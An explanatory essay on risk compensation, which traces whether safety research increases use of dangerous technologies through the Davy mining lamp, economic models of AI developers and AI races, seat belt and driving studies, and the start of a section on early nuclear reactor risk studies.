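# Whether safety research lowers the barriers to deploying risky technologies

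## What the worry is, with the miners' safety lamp as first case

Safety research measures, explains or reduces the chance that a technology causes harm. Most people who do it want to prevent accidents, and they often succeed. But fear of accidents is one reason people avoid using a dangerous technology. Research that reduces the danger may also reduce this reluctance, and the extra use that follows causes harm of its own. That harm can offset some or all of the safety gain, or exceed it. This is usually called risk compensation, which means more use, or more dangerous use, in response to a safety improvement.

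People have raised the worry about car safety rules, studies of nuclear reactor accidents, research on cooling the Earth with reflective particles, and the training methods that made language models fit to sell as chatbots. The miners' safety lamp of 1815–16 is a much older case. We start with it because a man who ran coal mines explained the whole mechanism to Parliament in a few sentences, and we can check his explanation against death counts, though these are less reliable than people who cite them tend to assume.

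### How the lamp worked

Coal seams give off methane, which miners called firedamp. It explodes on contact with a flame when mixed with enough air, and miners worked by candlelight. On 25 May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015), a lecture on the lamp's history, describes how local clergy and gentry then formed a society at Sunderland to prevent such accidents, and in 1815 got the chemist Sir Humphry Davy to take an interest.

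Davy's solution came out of experiments with narrow tubes, which Thomas (2015) describes in *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world*. In a tube a quarter of an inch wide, a flame in a mixture of coal gas and air took about a second to travel one foot. In a tube a seventh of an inch wide, Davy could not get the mixture to explode. Flame also passed less easily through metal tubes than through glass ones of the same width, which Davy attributed to the metal carrying heat away. He already knew that firedamp needs a higher temperature to ignite than several other inflammable gases. So a small enough metal opening cools the burning gas until it can no longer light the gas on the other side.

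Fine wire gauze is a sheet of such openings. When a cylinder of it surrounds an oil flame, firedamp can drift in and burn inside, sometimes until the wire glows red, without igniting the gas outside. The coarsest gauze that Davy found safe had 625 holes per square inch.

John Buddle, the leading colliery manager of the north-east, had the lamp in general use in all his gassy pits by June 1816. In a letter that Thomas quotes, he told Davy that the invention was "calculated to prolong our supply of mineral coal". Within months of the first trials, one of the lamp's main promoters expected it to increase mining and saw this as a benefit.

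Thirteen years later Buddle told a House of Lords committee about the results, in testimony printed as *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829). He thought the lamp had reduced explosions of the old sort. But he reckoned that the loss of life had been "nearly about the same" over the previous 34 years, though the lamp had been in use for a little under half of them. He attributed this to owners now working far more dangerous mines, which they could not have worked without the lamp. Old collieries had reopened and were producing some of the best coal.

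### What happened to deaths

A House of Commons committee on mine accidents took up the question in 1835. Boyd, in *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879), gives its figures: 447 recorded deaths in the eighteen years before safety lamps came in, and 538 in the eighteen years after. That is a rise of about 20 percent. The committee put it down to larger output, more extensive workings and the opening of "more fiery" seams, which is close to what Buddle had said. (Boyd also has Buddle telling the Lords that *more* people had died since the lamp. The printed testimony has "nearly about the same".)

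Later writers usually take the two counts to cover Durham and Northumberland, though Boyd names no county. The committee conceded that it had failed to get accurate numbers because the returns were defective and many counties sent none. Its totals are also hard to reconcile. It estimated 954 deaths for the twenty-five years before 1835, or from around 1810. The two eighteen-year counts add up to 985 and reach back to about 1798. If all these figures covered the same pits, only about thirty people would have died in the dozen years before 1810, give or take a year's deaths. But Boyd lists two explosions in 1805 alone that killed 73. The counts must therefore come from different areas or from different returns.

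The comparison is also biased because officials recorded more of the deaths in the period after the lamp. Before 1814, coroners did not usually hold inquests on men who died in pits, and owners preferred it that way. Inquests became frequent after the Sunderland society complained to the magistrates. Better record-keeping could therefore account for some of the 20 percent, conceivably all of it.

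Comparing deaths before and after the lamp also requires accounting for coal output, which was growing. Boyd puts British output at ten million tons in 1800 and fifteen million in 1816, a rise of half before the lamp could have had any effect. If output in the north-east averaged even a quarter more in the eighteen years after 1816 than in the eighteen years before, deaths per ton fell even though recorded deaths rose. James reports that they did fall. He writes that deaths per million tons in the north-eastern coalfield rose steeply up to 1815, dropped just as steeply afterwards, and then declined gradually, apart from a jump in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95. He doesn't print the numbers behind this curve, so readers have only a historian's summary and can't recompute the rates.

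Deaths per miner are even harder to estimate. Buddle estimated in 1829 that the pits of the Tyne and Wear employed about 21,000 people above and below ground. If the 538 deaths belong to those pits, that makes thirty a year, or roughly 1.4 per thousand workers. Murray and Silvestre's *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* reports 169 accident deaths among nearly 100,000 French coal miners in 1885, or about 1.7 per thousand. Tyneside in the 1820s is unlikely to have been safer than France sixty years later, so the committee's count probably missed many deaths from roof falls and other ordinary accidents, which Buddle thought did more damage than explosions. Without a similar headcount for 1800, nobody can tell from these figures whether the average miner's risk rose or fell.

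The evidence supports only fairly modest conclusions. Recorded deaths stayed level or rose somewhat, output very probably rose by more, and deaths per ton probably fell.

### What else was killing miners

There are other possible explanations besides Buddle's. The Pitt Rivers Museum, which holds several of these lamps, dates the increase in explosions to when miners began digging deeper in the late eighteenth century, decades before Davy's lamp. Some of the deaths after 1816 would surely have happened anyway as pits went deeper. The deaths should be compared with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the research in question, and a count of deaths before and after doesn't show that. On the other hand, the steep peak in deaths per ton just before 1815 could make the lamp look more effective than it was. A few disasters on the scale of Felling can produce such a peak,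 and the rate might then have fallen without a new lamp.

Many people at the time blamed bad ventilation most. After an explosion at the St Hilda pit in 1839, a committee at South Shields studied the subject for three years. According to The Spectator's 1843 review of its findings, *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines*, one colliery drew the air for more than seventy miles of passages through a single shaft thirteen and a half feet across, because extra shafts cost money. Airflow also depended on doors that small children opened and shut. Thirty-four people died in Jarrow pit in 1826 because an eight-year-old had left one open. The miners agreed with the committee. Hansard for 12 March 1845 records a petition from 3,000 Durham colliers who blamed bad ventilation for many of the fatal accidents.

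The lamp had faults. One broken wire left a hole big enough for flame to get through. Davy had also found that an air current of six or seven feet per second would blow the flame against the gauze and heat it enough to set off the gas outside, and he published a warning and designed shields. Boyd reports that Buddle's standard air current in 1813 moved at three feet per second through an opening of thirty to forty square feet. A man walking briskly into that current with a lamp was already close to Davy's limit. By 1829 Buddle wanted 18,000 cubic feet of air a minute in one of his collieries, which would have to move at between seven and a half and ten feet per second through an opening of the old size. Engineers could widen the airways or split the current, so the air in any given pit need not have moved that fast, but more ventilation, the obvious remedy for firedamp, made the existing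 lamp less safe. Murray and Silvestre add that the early lamps would not stay lit in moving air, and that a miner whose lamp went out might try to relight it in gas. In 1868 nearly all the safety lamps in British mines were still variants of the early designs.

The light was also poor. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* recounts that trade-press reporters went down several pits in 1866 and concluded that poor light had indirectly caused many deaths. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions*, from the 1850s, claimed that explosions had greatly increased since the lamp came in and blamed the colliers' ignorance and carelessness. The South Shields committee had looked into whether the men were careless. It reported "incessant care and watchfulness" in almost every pit it saw, and blamed the system of ventilation instead.

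These causes relate to the lamp in different ways. Mines were getting deeper regardless of the lamp. A torn gauze or a flame blown through the mesh is a failure of the device itself. Neglected ventilation is harder to attribute, because the owners' thrift explains part of it and their confidence in the lamp may explain another part.

### Risk per use and total risk

Much of the confusion about the lamp goes away once two quantities have separate names. Risk per use is the expected harm from one unit of use: a ton of coal, a mile driven, a year of running a reactor. Total risk is risk per use multiplied by the amount of use. In symbols,

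H = r × n

where H is total harm, r is harm per use and n is the amount of use. If a safety improvement halves r, H goes up only if n more than doubles. In general, if r falls by a fraction c, then n has to grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − c) before total harm rises. For a 20 percent improvement that factor is 1.25. For a 90 percent improvement it is 10.

French mining at the end of the nineteenth century came close to the break-even point. Murray and Silvestre report that output rose from 18 million tons in 1885 to 33 million in 1903, while annual deaths hardly changed. So n grew by a factor of about 1.8, r (the risk per ton) fell by about 45 percent, and H stayed about the same. The number of miners grew by only two-thirds, so the risk to each miner fell slightly less, by about 40 percent.

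The arithmetic changes where fear had kept n at zero. Nobody dies working a seam that is too gassy to work. Once a lamp makes the seam workable, miners die there at the new rate, and only perfect safety could bring the total back to zero. The Wallsend explosion of 1835, which killed 102 men and boys while the Commons committee was sitting, happened in a colliery working such a seam. Buddle told the inquest that only the Davy lamp had made it possible to work there.

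Real coalfields contain both kinds of seam, so a lamp can raise total deaths while lowering deaths per ton. In an invented example, a district raises ten million tons a year from ordinary seams at four deaths per million tons, or forty deaths. A new lamp halves that rate, so the same coal now causes twenty deaths. The lamp also opens some fiery seams, which yield three million tons at eight deaths per million, adding twenty-four. Total deaths rise by 10 percent, to forty-four, while deaths per million tons fall from 4 to about 3.4, and the lamp has not made coal more dangerous to dig in any seam. This is roughly what Buddle was claiming about the north-east. How strongly n responds to a change in r is a separate question, which economists have modelled formally and tested on drivers.

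### Why more deaths need not mean more net harm

Even if the lamp did raise total deaths, that would not settle whether Davy did more harm than good. Total risk covers only the harm from the technology itself, while net harm also accounts for the benefits of the extra use and the harm done by whatever that use replaced.

The lamp's benefit was a large amount of coal, at a time when British industry ran on it. What the lamp replaced is less clear. If owners had left the fiery seams alone, some of that coal would have come from other pits, where miners also died. Where men had worked in gas before the lamp, they had used the light of the steel mill, a wheel cranked against flints to make a stream of sparks. Buddle told the Lords that the mill could itself set off an explosion. In places where the lamp took over from the mill, it was better for both safety and coal production.

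It also matters who bears each part of the total. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the use. Mine owners decided which seams to open, but it was the miners who died. The owners did risk money, since Buddle said that no company would insure a colliery, and a single pit could cost more than £30,000 to sink. But after the Haswell explosion, James notes, a verdict of accident meant that they owed the families no compensation. Buddle also told the Lords that there was not enough work to go round. This weakens the argument that miners accepted the risk in return for wages, because men short of work are badly placed to turn down a gassy pit. The argument does not apply at all to boys of eight, who were not weighing risks against wages. The owners gained from the lamp, and in 1817 a group of them presented Davy with silver plate worth £2,500.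 A total that adds up everybody's gains and losses could therefore favour the lamp even if the people underground were worse off.

### Three routes from safety research to use

A barrier to deployment is anything that keeps a technology from being used beyond study and testing, such as fear of accidents, laws, liability, cost or poor performance. Safety research can lower such a barrier in three ways, all of which occurred with the miners' safety lamp.

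Use may grow because the danger really falls. This requires risk reduction, which is safety research that changes the technology or its handling so that each use is less dangerous. To show that use grew for this reason, we would want evidence that harm per use dropped in comparable conditions and that the new use appeared where danger had been the obstacle. Comparable conditions could mean the same seam before and after, but not a whole coalfield whose mix of seams has shifted. Buddle's reopened collieries meet the second requirement. The only evidence for the first is his opinion that explosions had lessened and the regional trend that James describes.

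People may merely believe that the danger has fallen. The sign is that use grows or precautions lapse while the measured risk per use stays the same or gets worse. The South Shields committee thought it had found a case. It concluded that mine owners and managers had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" and comparatively neglected ventilation, which was safer and mattered more. Risk assessment, meaning research that estimates a danger without changing the technology, affects behavior only through what people believe, and it can make them more or less careful. Davy's finding about air currents was risk assessment, and it should have made people more careful. But the Spectator mentions a witness with long experience of mines who told a parliamentary committee that he had never heard the lamp could explode until Buddle said so in that room.

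The same work may also make the technology perform better, so that people would want it even if they cared nothing for safety. To test for this, one would look at whether it was adopted where danger had not been the obstacle, whether users talk about cost and convenience, and what happens to a rival that is safer but worse to work with. Cranking the steel mill had been hard labour for two people taking turns, while a Davy lamp cost five or six shillings and needed no one to work it. But the lamp was dimmer than a candle, and the Commons committee found that some districts disliked it for that reason, not because they doubted its safety. So the lamp performed better only where candles were already ruled out.

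The fate of a rival lamp is better evidence. In 1835 the Commons committee tested every safety lamp it knew of, and only a design by Upton and Roberts passed. Five years later, according to The Spectator, no mine in the north had adopted it. A sudden movement of the hand or a breath of air through the holes at the bottom put it out. The South Shields committee thought it a perfect lamp for careful men of science, but expected miners trying to keep it alight to be in more danger than with a common gauze lamp.

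## When safety work raises total risk: two models and the evidence from driving

Whether a safety improvement raises total risk depends on how much people were holding back because of the danger, and on how they respond when the danger falls. Two fairly simple models of this choice, one with a single developer and one with several competing developers, differ on how easily total risk rises. Neither gives realistic estimates of the size of the effect. The best evidence on size comes from drivers, whose cars have been getting safer since the 1960s.

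### One developer

The economist Philip Trammell sets out the single-developer case in *Notes on risk compensation*. His running example is an AI lab, though he points out that nothing in the algebra is specific to AI. A developer decides how far to push a technology that will either cause a catastrophe or turn out safe. C stands for how capable the technology is or how widely the developer deploys it. S stands for safety work, which other people have already done by the time the developer chooses C. The probability of survival is

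P = e^(−C/S)

With C at zero, survival is certain. More C lowers P, and more S raises P for any given C above zero. C corresponds to n, the amount of use in the earlier formula for total risk, and 1/S corresponds to r, the risk per use, so C/S is the total risk.

The developer counts a catastrophe as zero and survival as C + k. Here k is the value of life without the technology, compared with the catastrophe. So the developer maximizes

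P × (C + k) = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more C makes survival more valuable and also less likely. The derivative with respect to C is e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], which is zero when C + k = S. The developer therefore chooses

C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is at most k

and putting this back into the first formula gives, for S above k,

P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is zero, the exponent is −1 for any S. Survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work anyone does, because the developer uses up every gain. If k is negative, meaning that the developer thinks life without the technology is worse than the catastrophe, safety work raises survival. But k is surely more often positive, and then safety work lowers survival.

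When k = 1, the developer deploys nothing at S = 1 and survival is certain. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1 and survival drops to 0.61. Survival is 0.45 at S = 5 and 0.41 at S = 10. Between S = 2 and S = 5, the risk per use falls by 60 percent. A 2.5-fold increase in use would cancel that reduction, but use increases fourfold.

Trammell explains this result by comparing the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If carrots get cheaper, the shopper will probably buy more of them, but may buy more, fewer or the same number of potatoes. In the model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Safety work acts like a fall in the price of carrots, because doubling S lets the developer have twice the capability at the same chance of survival. With k at zero, the developer chooses more capability and the same chance of survival. With a positive k, it treats the two more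 like substitutes and gives up some survival for more capability.

The result depends on a safety improvement letting the developer scale up C by some fixed factor, from any starting point, without lowering P. The exponential formula isn't essential. Trammell shows that with P = 1 − C²/S and k = 0, the probability of survival stays at two-thirds instead of 37 percent.

The order of events matters more, because if the developer fixed C before other people added safety work, survival would go up. Trammell thinks reality lies between that case and his model, since developers respond to safety work but only after a lag. He also omits a separate effect that economists call crowding out, in which a developer does less safety work itself because others have done some.

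### When there is a limit to useful deployment

Aviation is a counterexample to the model, which, taken literally, implies that safety work on a technology people can live without never saves lives overall. Trammell says that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. So early safety work increased the number of accidents. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, more safety work greatly lowered the risk per flight, and airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response.

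He gets this result by capping C. If C can't go above 4, and k = 1 again, survival is 0.45 at S = 5, 0.67 at S = 10 and 0.90 at S = 40. The chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 55 percent and then falls to 10 percent. Survival is the same at S = 8 as at S = 2, despite four times as much safety work, and it is lowest between those two points.

Compensation should therefore be strongest where danger keeps use far below the level it would otherwise reach. Trammell gives the example of heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol partly because its danger puts most people off. He thinks that if someone made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably overtake alcohol in popularity and eventually in deaths.

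### Outsiders and mistaken developers

The developer in this example never loses from safety work, because it could always leave C unchanged and enjoy the lower risk. It raises C only when it expects to do better still. Other people may lose when it does. Suppose an outsider gets zero in a catastrophe and 1 + 0.2C after survival, so the outsider gains from the technology at only a fifth of the developer's rate. We added this outsider to Trammell's model and calculated the payoffs in the table ourselves, with k = 1 and C capped at 4.

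| Safety work S | Deployment C | Survival P | Developer's expected payoff | Outsider's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.67 | 3.35 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.52 | 1.63 |

The outsider is worse off than with no deployment at all until S reaches about 6.8. Because 1 + 0.2C equals 0.2 × (C + 5), the outsider has the same preferences as a developer whose k is 5, and would leave the technology unused until S passed 5. From S = 9 upward, both would choose full deployment. The externality here therefore does harm in the middle range of S, where the technology is safe enough for the people who profit from it but not for everyone else.

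Mistakes about risk can do more damage than externalities. Suppose S is 2, but the developer trusts a safety measure that doesn't work and believes S is 5. It chooses C = 4, and survival is 0.14 instead of 0.61. If S does rise from 2 to 5 but the developer doesn't notice, it leaves C at 1, and survival rises to 0.82.

If a developer always thinks S is twice its true value, survival is lower at every level of S at which it deploys anything. But Trammell shows that this constant bias doesn't change the direction of the effect, so more safety work still lowers survival if k is positive. A mistake about how much a *particular* piece of safety work adds does change the outcome. One commenter on the post argued that AI developers and safety researchers differ mostly in their beliefs about the risk, and not much in their preferences. Trammell thought their preferences differed too, but accepted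 that beliefs could well be the bigger difference.

### Several developers in competition

The second model comes from a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned the model into a web app, introduces it with a puzzle. In it, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, meaning to make them act according to our values, and tell every company and government about it. Why are the deployed systems still as risky as before several years later?

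In this model each company faces a tradeoff between safety and performance. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if it avoids disaster. A safety breakthrough raises the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A company that keeps its performance the same becomes safer, but it can instead use the breakthrough to increase performance and get ahead of its rivals, who have the same breakthrough and the same incentive. Modeling Cooperation says that this can cancel the entire safety benefit.

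To show why rivalry matters so much, we combined Trammell's survival formula with a contest in which two labs compete for a prize worth 1. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of total C, and each also values survival at 1, win or lose. Survival depends on total C. A lone lab that was sure of the prize would have no reason to raise C above the bare minimum, so the risk would be close to zero. With two labs at equal C, an extra unit of C raises a lab's chance of winning by 1/(4C), but the added danger is a loss of 1.5/S, because the lab stands to lose the value of survival plus half a prize. These balance when each lab's C is S/6, for a total of S/3, and survival is then e^(−1/3), or about 0.72. This result doesn't depend on S, because if safety work doubles, both labs double C, which leaves their relative positions and the risk unchanged. With a third lab, survival falls to 0.61.

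In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use the same rule for who wins in a model where developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. They find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of disaster as low as one likes, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can focus on safety instead of performance. Smaller subsidies can make disaster more likely. They also point out that the tradeoff between safety and performance can be weak or absent. For instance, few people would buy a self-driving car unless it was both capable and safe.

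There is a little evidence that people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race adjusted to what their opponent had done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The race was only a game, though, so nobody could cause a real accident.

Competition also creates an externality among developers, because each lab's speed adds to a danger that all of them share, and each counts only part of that danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates this effect from the incentive to win the prize. In his baseline scenario, three racing labs go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months. A common rule on research spending would extend that to 69 months. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize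 and the rest from the shared hazard, although the split depends on which he removes first. Racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in this scenario. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers that to 53.6 percent, and the common rule lowers it to 4.1 percent.

Gan took the 75 percent from another group's worked example and says his numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates. A more basic problem for all these models is that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes. So S has no known value for any real AI system, and we can't tell where a developer falls in the table above.

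### When the authors expect a net rise

Trager and colleagues' model has its own version of Trammell's ceiling. If a company is already at a level where more performance is prohibitively expensive, it can't convert a safety gain into performance, so the gain lowers the risk. Oddly, this means safety research helps most when companies don't care about safety, because those companies are already at the limit. Companies that are somewhat careful have room to become more reckless, and for them only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help. Modeling Cooperation cautions that a safety improvement might itself raise the performance limit. Companies at the limit would then offset some of the safety gain by increasing performance, though probably less than companies far from the limit would.

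The two models require different conditions for total risk to rise. In the competitive model, the safety improvement must work at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical rule must determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions restrictive and considers the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Trammell's model produces a net rise without competition, provided that k is positive and the ceiling is far away. But it also assumes that safety work scales. Doubling S helps an enormous deployment as much as a small one, because the developer can then double C from any starting point without lowering the chance of survival.

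Plenty of safety work doesn't scale to more capable systems. A test that catches the known faults of today's system may not make one ten times as capable any safer. In that case it gives a developer no reason to build the more capable system sooner, unless the developer misjudges what the test shows. The miners' lamp did scale, since the same gauze worked in both mild and gassy seams. Trammell's more-than-full compensation seems most plausible for general-purpose methods like the gauze, and less so for narrow fixes. He thinks compensation is usually only partial.

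### Are developers holding back?

Both models depend on developers restraining themselves. One commenter's main objection to applying Trammell's argument to AI was that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", and AI companies did not seem to be giving up much for the sake of safety. If that continues, they have no restraint to relax, and safety work lowers risk without being offset.

Trammell largely agreed about the present but replied that this could change. He argued that while AI systems are neither very capable nor very dangerous, fear of accidents does little to hold developers back. A system that offered enormous benefits along with a large risk of disaster would give them a reason to stop well short of what they could build, and safety work would then weaken that reason. Later, in 2026, AI developers paused some training and held back some releases, so there is now at least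 some restraint that safety work could relax.

The commenter also argued that even when everyone is being careful, the worst danger is a developer who thinks the risk is much lower than the others do and goes ahead. A lot of technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. Trammell welcomed this argument and said that worry about compensation could be a reason to keep safety work focused on helping people agree about risk. The argument also fits the numbers above, where overestimating S did far more harm than estimating it correctly.

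The practical test is what a developer would do differently if the danger disappeared. Compensation should be small if the developer would change little. But if it would release a system it has been withholding, a safety improvement may well lead to that release.

### Choosing safety work

Assuming the only aim is to maximize the probability of survival, Trammell advises favoring safety work whose benefits arrive long before anyone can respond with more deployment, because risk is lower in the meantime.

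He also prefers work that helps modest systems more than powerful ones. In his model, with k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and survival is 0.61. An improvement that raises S to 5 for all systems leads the developer to choose C = 4, and survival falls to 0.45. If the same improvement worked only for systems up to C = 1, the developer would stay at C = 1, because anything larger would be as dangerous as before, and survival would rise to 0.82. Trammell admits that there are other reasons to work on the most capable systems, for example that fewer people are already doing it.

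Another suggestion is to favor safety work that people underrate, but this is hard to do because developers have to know about a method to use it. A commenter proposed a more practical counterpart, which is to say publicly when a safety measure achieves less than people think. Trammell also suggests looking at who makes the decision. Where safety work mainly makes capability easier to pursue, he expects more risk compensation from developers who have a good life to lose, since they were the ones holding back.

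Finally, he recommends considering approaches other than making the technology safer. A government could limit capability or deployment while requiring more safety work, which amounts to imposing the ceiling from his model. Once C can't rise, every gain in S raises survival. Researchers could also test systems and tell developers that the risk is higher than they think. He notes that these approaches might also backfire, for other reasons.

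### Peltzman and his critics

The best-known attempt to measure risk compensation is the economist Sam Peltzman's article *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s, American regulators required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without these devices, so the rules should have cut deaths by about a sixth.

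Peltzman compared actual deaths with an estimate of deaths without the rules. In an interview, Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant couldn't find any benefit. The most confident conclusion of his shorter 1975 article, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), is that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". His data over time suggested that the rules saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents. He attributed this to drivers offsetting part of the added safety with faster or riskier driving. His longer study of the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman 1975), was more cautious, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

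Peltzman's result depends on his estimate of how many deaths would have occurred without the rules, and critics soon challenged it. Joksch's 1976 *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations Peltzman had fitted to the yearly data and found them too unstable to predict what deaths would have been. Joksch also objected that some variables were arbitrary or correlated with each other, and that important factors were missing. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and concluded that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting behavior.

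Data on individual vehicles avoid much of the difficulty with national trends. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, adjusting for vehicle type and age. He estimated that the federal standards prevented about 37,000 deaths over the four years. Cars built to the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, where Peltzman's theory predicts more. Drivers of newer cars may differ from drivers of older ones in ways these records miss, but the difference would have to be large to hide a complete offset.

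### Seat belt laws

Seat belt laws give a better test, because American states passed them at different times from December 1984 onward. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. They tested for compensation by looking at people outside the car. Belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belted drivers become careless, deaths among them should rise.

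Earlier studies compared belt use with deaths, but people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use can look harmful when it's only a response to danger. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using seat belt laws to predict belt use, then measuring how deaths changed with the part of belt use that came from the laws. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement) raised use by about 22 percentage points. Laws that let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else (secondary enforcement) raised it by about 11.

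Each percentage point increase in belt use saved around 136 lives a year in one of their two main specifications. They found no statistically significant effect on people outside the car. They estimate that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's figure of 5,536.

Compensation could explain some of that gap. Careless driving also kills people inside cars, and a test that covers only pedestrians and cyclists can't separate those deaths from the belt's own effect. If compensation explained the whole gap, it would have cancelled 46 to 73 percent of the benefit the government expected. But the gap could also plausibly come from differences in who obeys belt laws. Cohen and Einav cite earlier findings that cautious people are more likely to obey them, and cautious people probably crash less, so each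 of their belts saves fewer lives than average.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated the work on the laws and extended the data to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws were associated with a 5 to 9 percent fall in occupant deaths per mile. The main estimates again show no effect on people outside the car, but a few of the alternative estimates do. With states weighted by population, for example, three of four specifications show more deaths outside the car after a state tightened an existing law.

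During the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. A 5 percent fall in occupant deaths would save 1,750 people a year, and deaths outside the car would have to rise by 35 percent to cancel that. The main estimates are far below that, so seat belt laws very probably saved lives on balance, and any compensation they caused was partial.

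### Taxis and racing cars

Unlike seat belts, better brakes change how a car handles. In the 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes and left otherwise identical cabs with ordinary ones. The psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed both groups for three years, during which the company's taxis had 747 accidents. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant. Hidden sensors in ten cabs of each kind recorded extremely hard braking more often in those with anti-lock brakes. Observers who posed as passengers, and didn't know which brakes a cab had, saw drivers with anti-lock brakes take corners more sharply and keep to their lanes less well.

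This looks like more or less complete compensation, and the evidence about behavior is much better than the national statistics provide, though it comes from a single company and a single device. In the fourth year, accidents dropped sharply across the whole fleet. The researchers attributed the drop to a new policy under which drivers paid part of the repair costs and could lose their jobs over a bad record. That policy seems to have done more for safety than the change of brakes.

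Stock-car racing is closer to the competitive model. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied how NASCAR drivers responded as their cars became safer, using data from races instead of national totals, and found strong evidence of more reckless driving. Pope and Tollison (2010) studied the head and neck restraints that NASCAR made compulsory in 2001 and also found that drivers compensated. Trammell regards this as some of the strongest evidence of a large effect. He thinks the effect is large because driving slightly faster often makes a real difference to a racer's chance of winning, while a commuter who drives like a racer saves only a few minutes, so danger does much more to limit how fast racers drive.

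### From drivers to first deployments

Driver behavior is an imperfect guide to what happens when a technology is about to be used for the first time. Most Americans were already driving when the seat belt laws came in, so the laws couldn't lead people to take up driving in the way that a safety improvement can lead people to take up a technology nobody dares to use. The studies wouldn't have detected an increase in driving anyway. Anderson and colleagues measure deaths per mile, which can show whether driving became more dangerous but not whether people drove more because they felt safer.

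Compensation may also take longer to appear than a study lasts. Trammell points out that drivers need time to notice that cars have become safer, and that speed limits change slowly. This is less of a worry for seat belts, because longer-run data show that the number of lives saved held up for years after the laws passed. But researchers could make those estimates only because tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, which is enough to detect a change of 5 percent. Researchers and developers don't get that kind of feedback on a technology whose worst accident has never happened, so a developer could overestimate its safety for a long time without finding out.

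Incentives differ as well. Reckless drivers can be hurt along with the people they endanger, whereas a company that deploys a dangerous technology can leave much of the harm to outsiders. If the company is racing to be first to market, its position is also closer to a NASCAR driver's than a commuter's. Both differences suggest more compensation than the seat belt studies found, but we can't tell from the driving evidence how much more.

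## Reactor safety studies and the growth of nuclear power

American utilities ordered most of their nuclear reactors before any commercial reactor in the country had released a significant amount of radioactivity. Engineers therefore had to calculate the risk per reactor-year, because they couldn't measure it the way researchers measure deaths per mile driven. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, paid for the main attempts between 1957 and 1975. Critics suspected that it wanted the studies in order to sell reactors. They were largely right about the motive, but it is much harder to find an effect on how many reactors were built.

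The studies assessed risk, so they could lead to more reactors only by changing what people believed or what the law and regulators allowed.

### The 1957 worst case and the liability cap

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the fragments of split uranium atoms continue to decay. If the cooling water escapes and nothing replaces it, the fuel melts and releases large amounts of radioactive material, which a containment building is supposed to hold in.

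In 1957 Congress wanted to know how bad an accident could be if all of these protections failed. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) report usually called WASH-740, estimated the consequences for a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about a sixth as much as a typical reactor of the 1970s. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The AEC polled experts on how likely this was, and some refused to give a number. It settled on roughly one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

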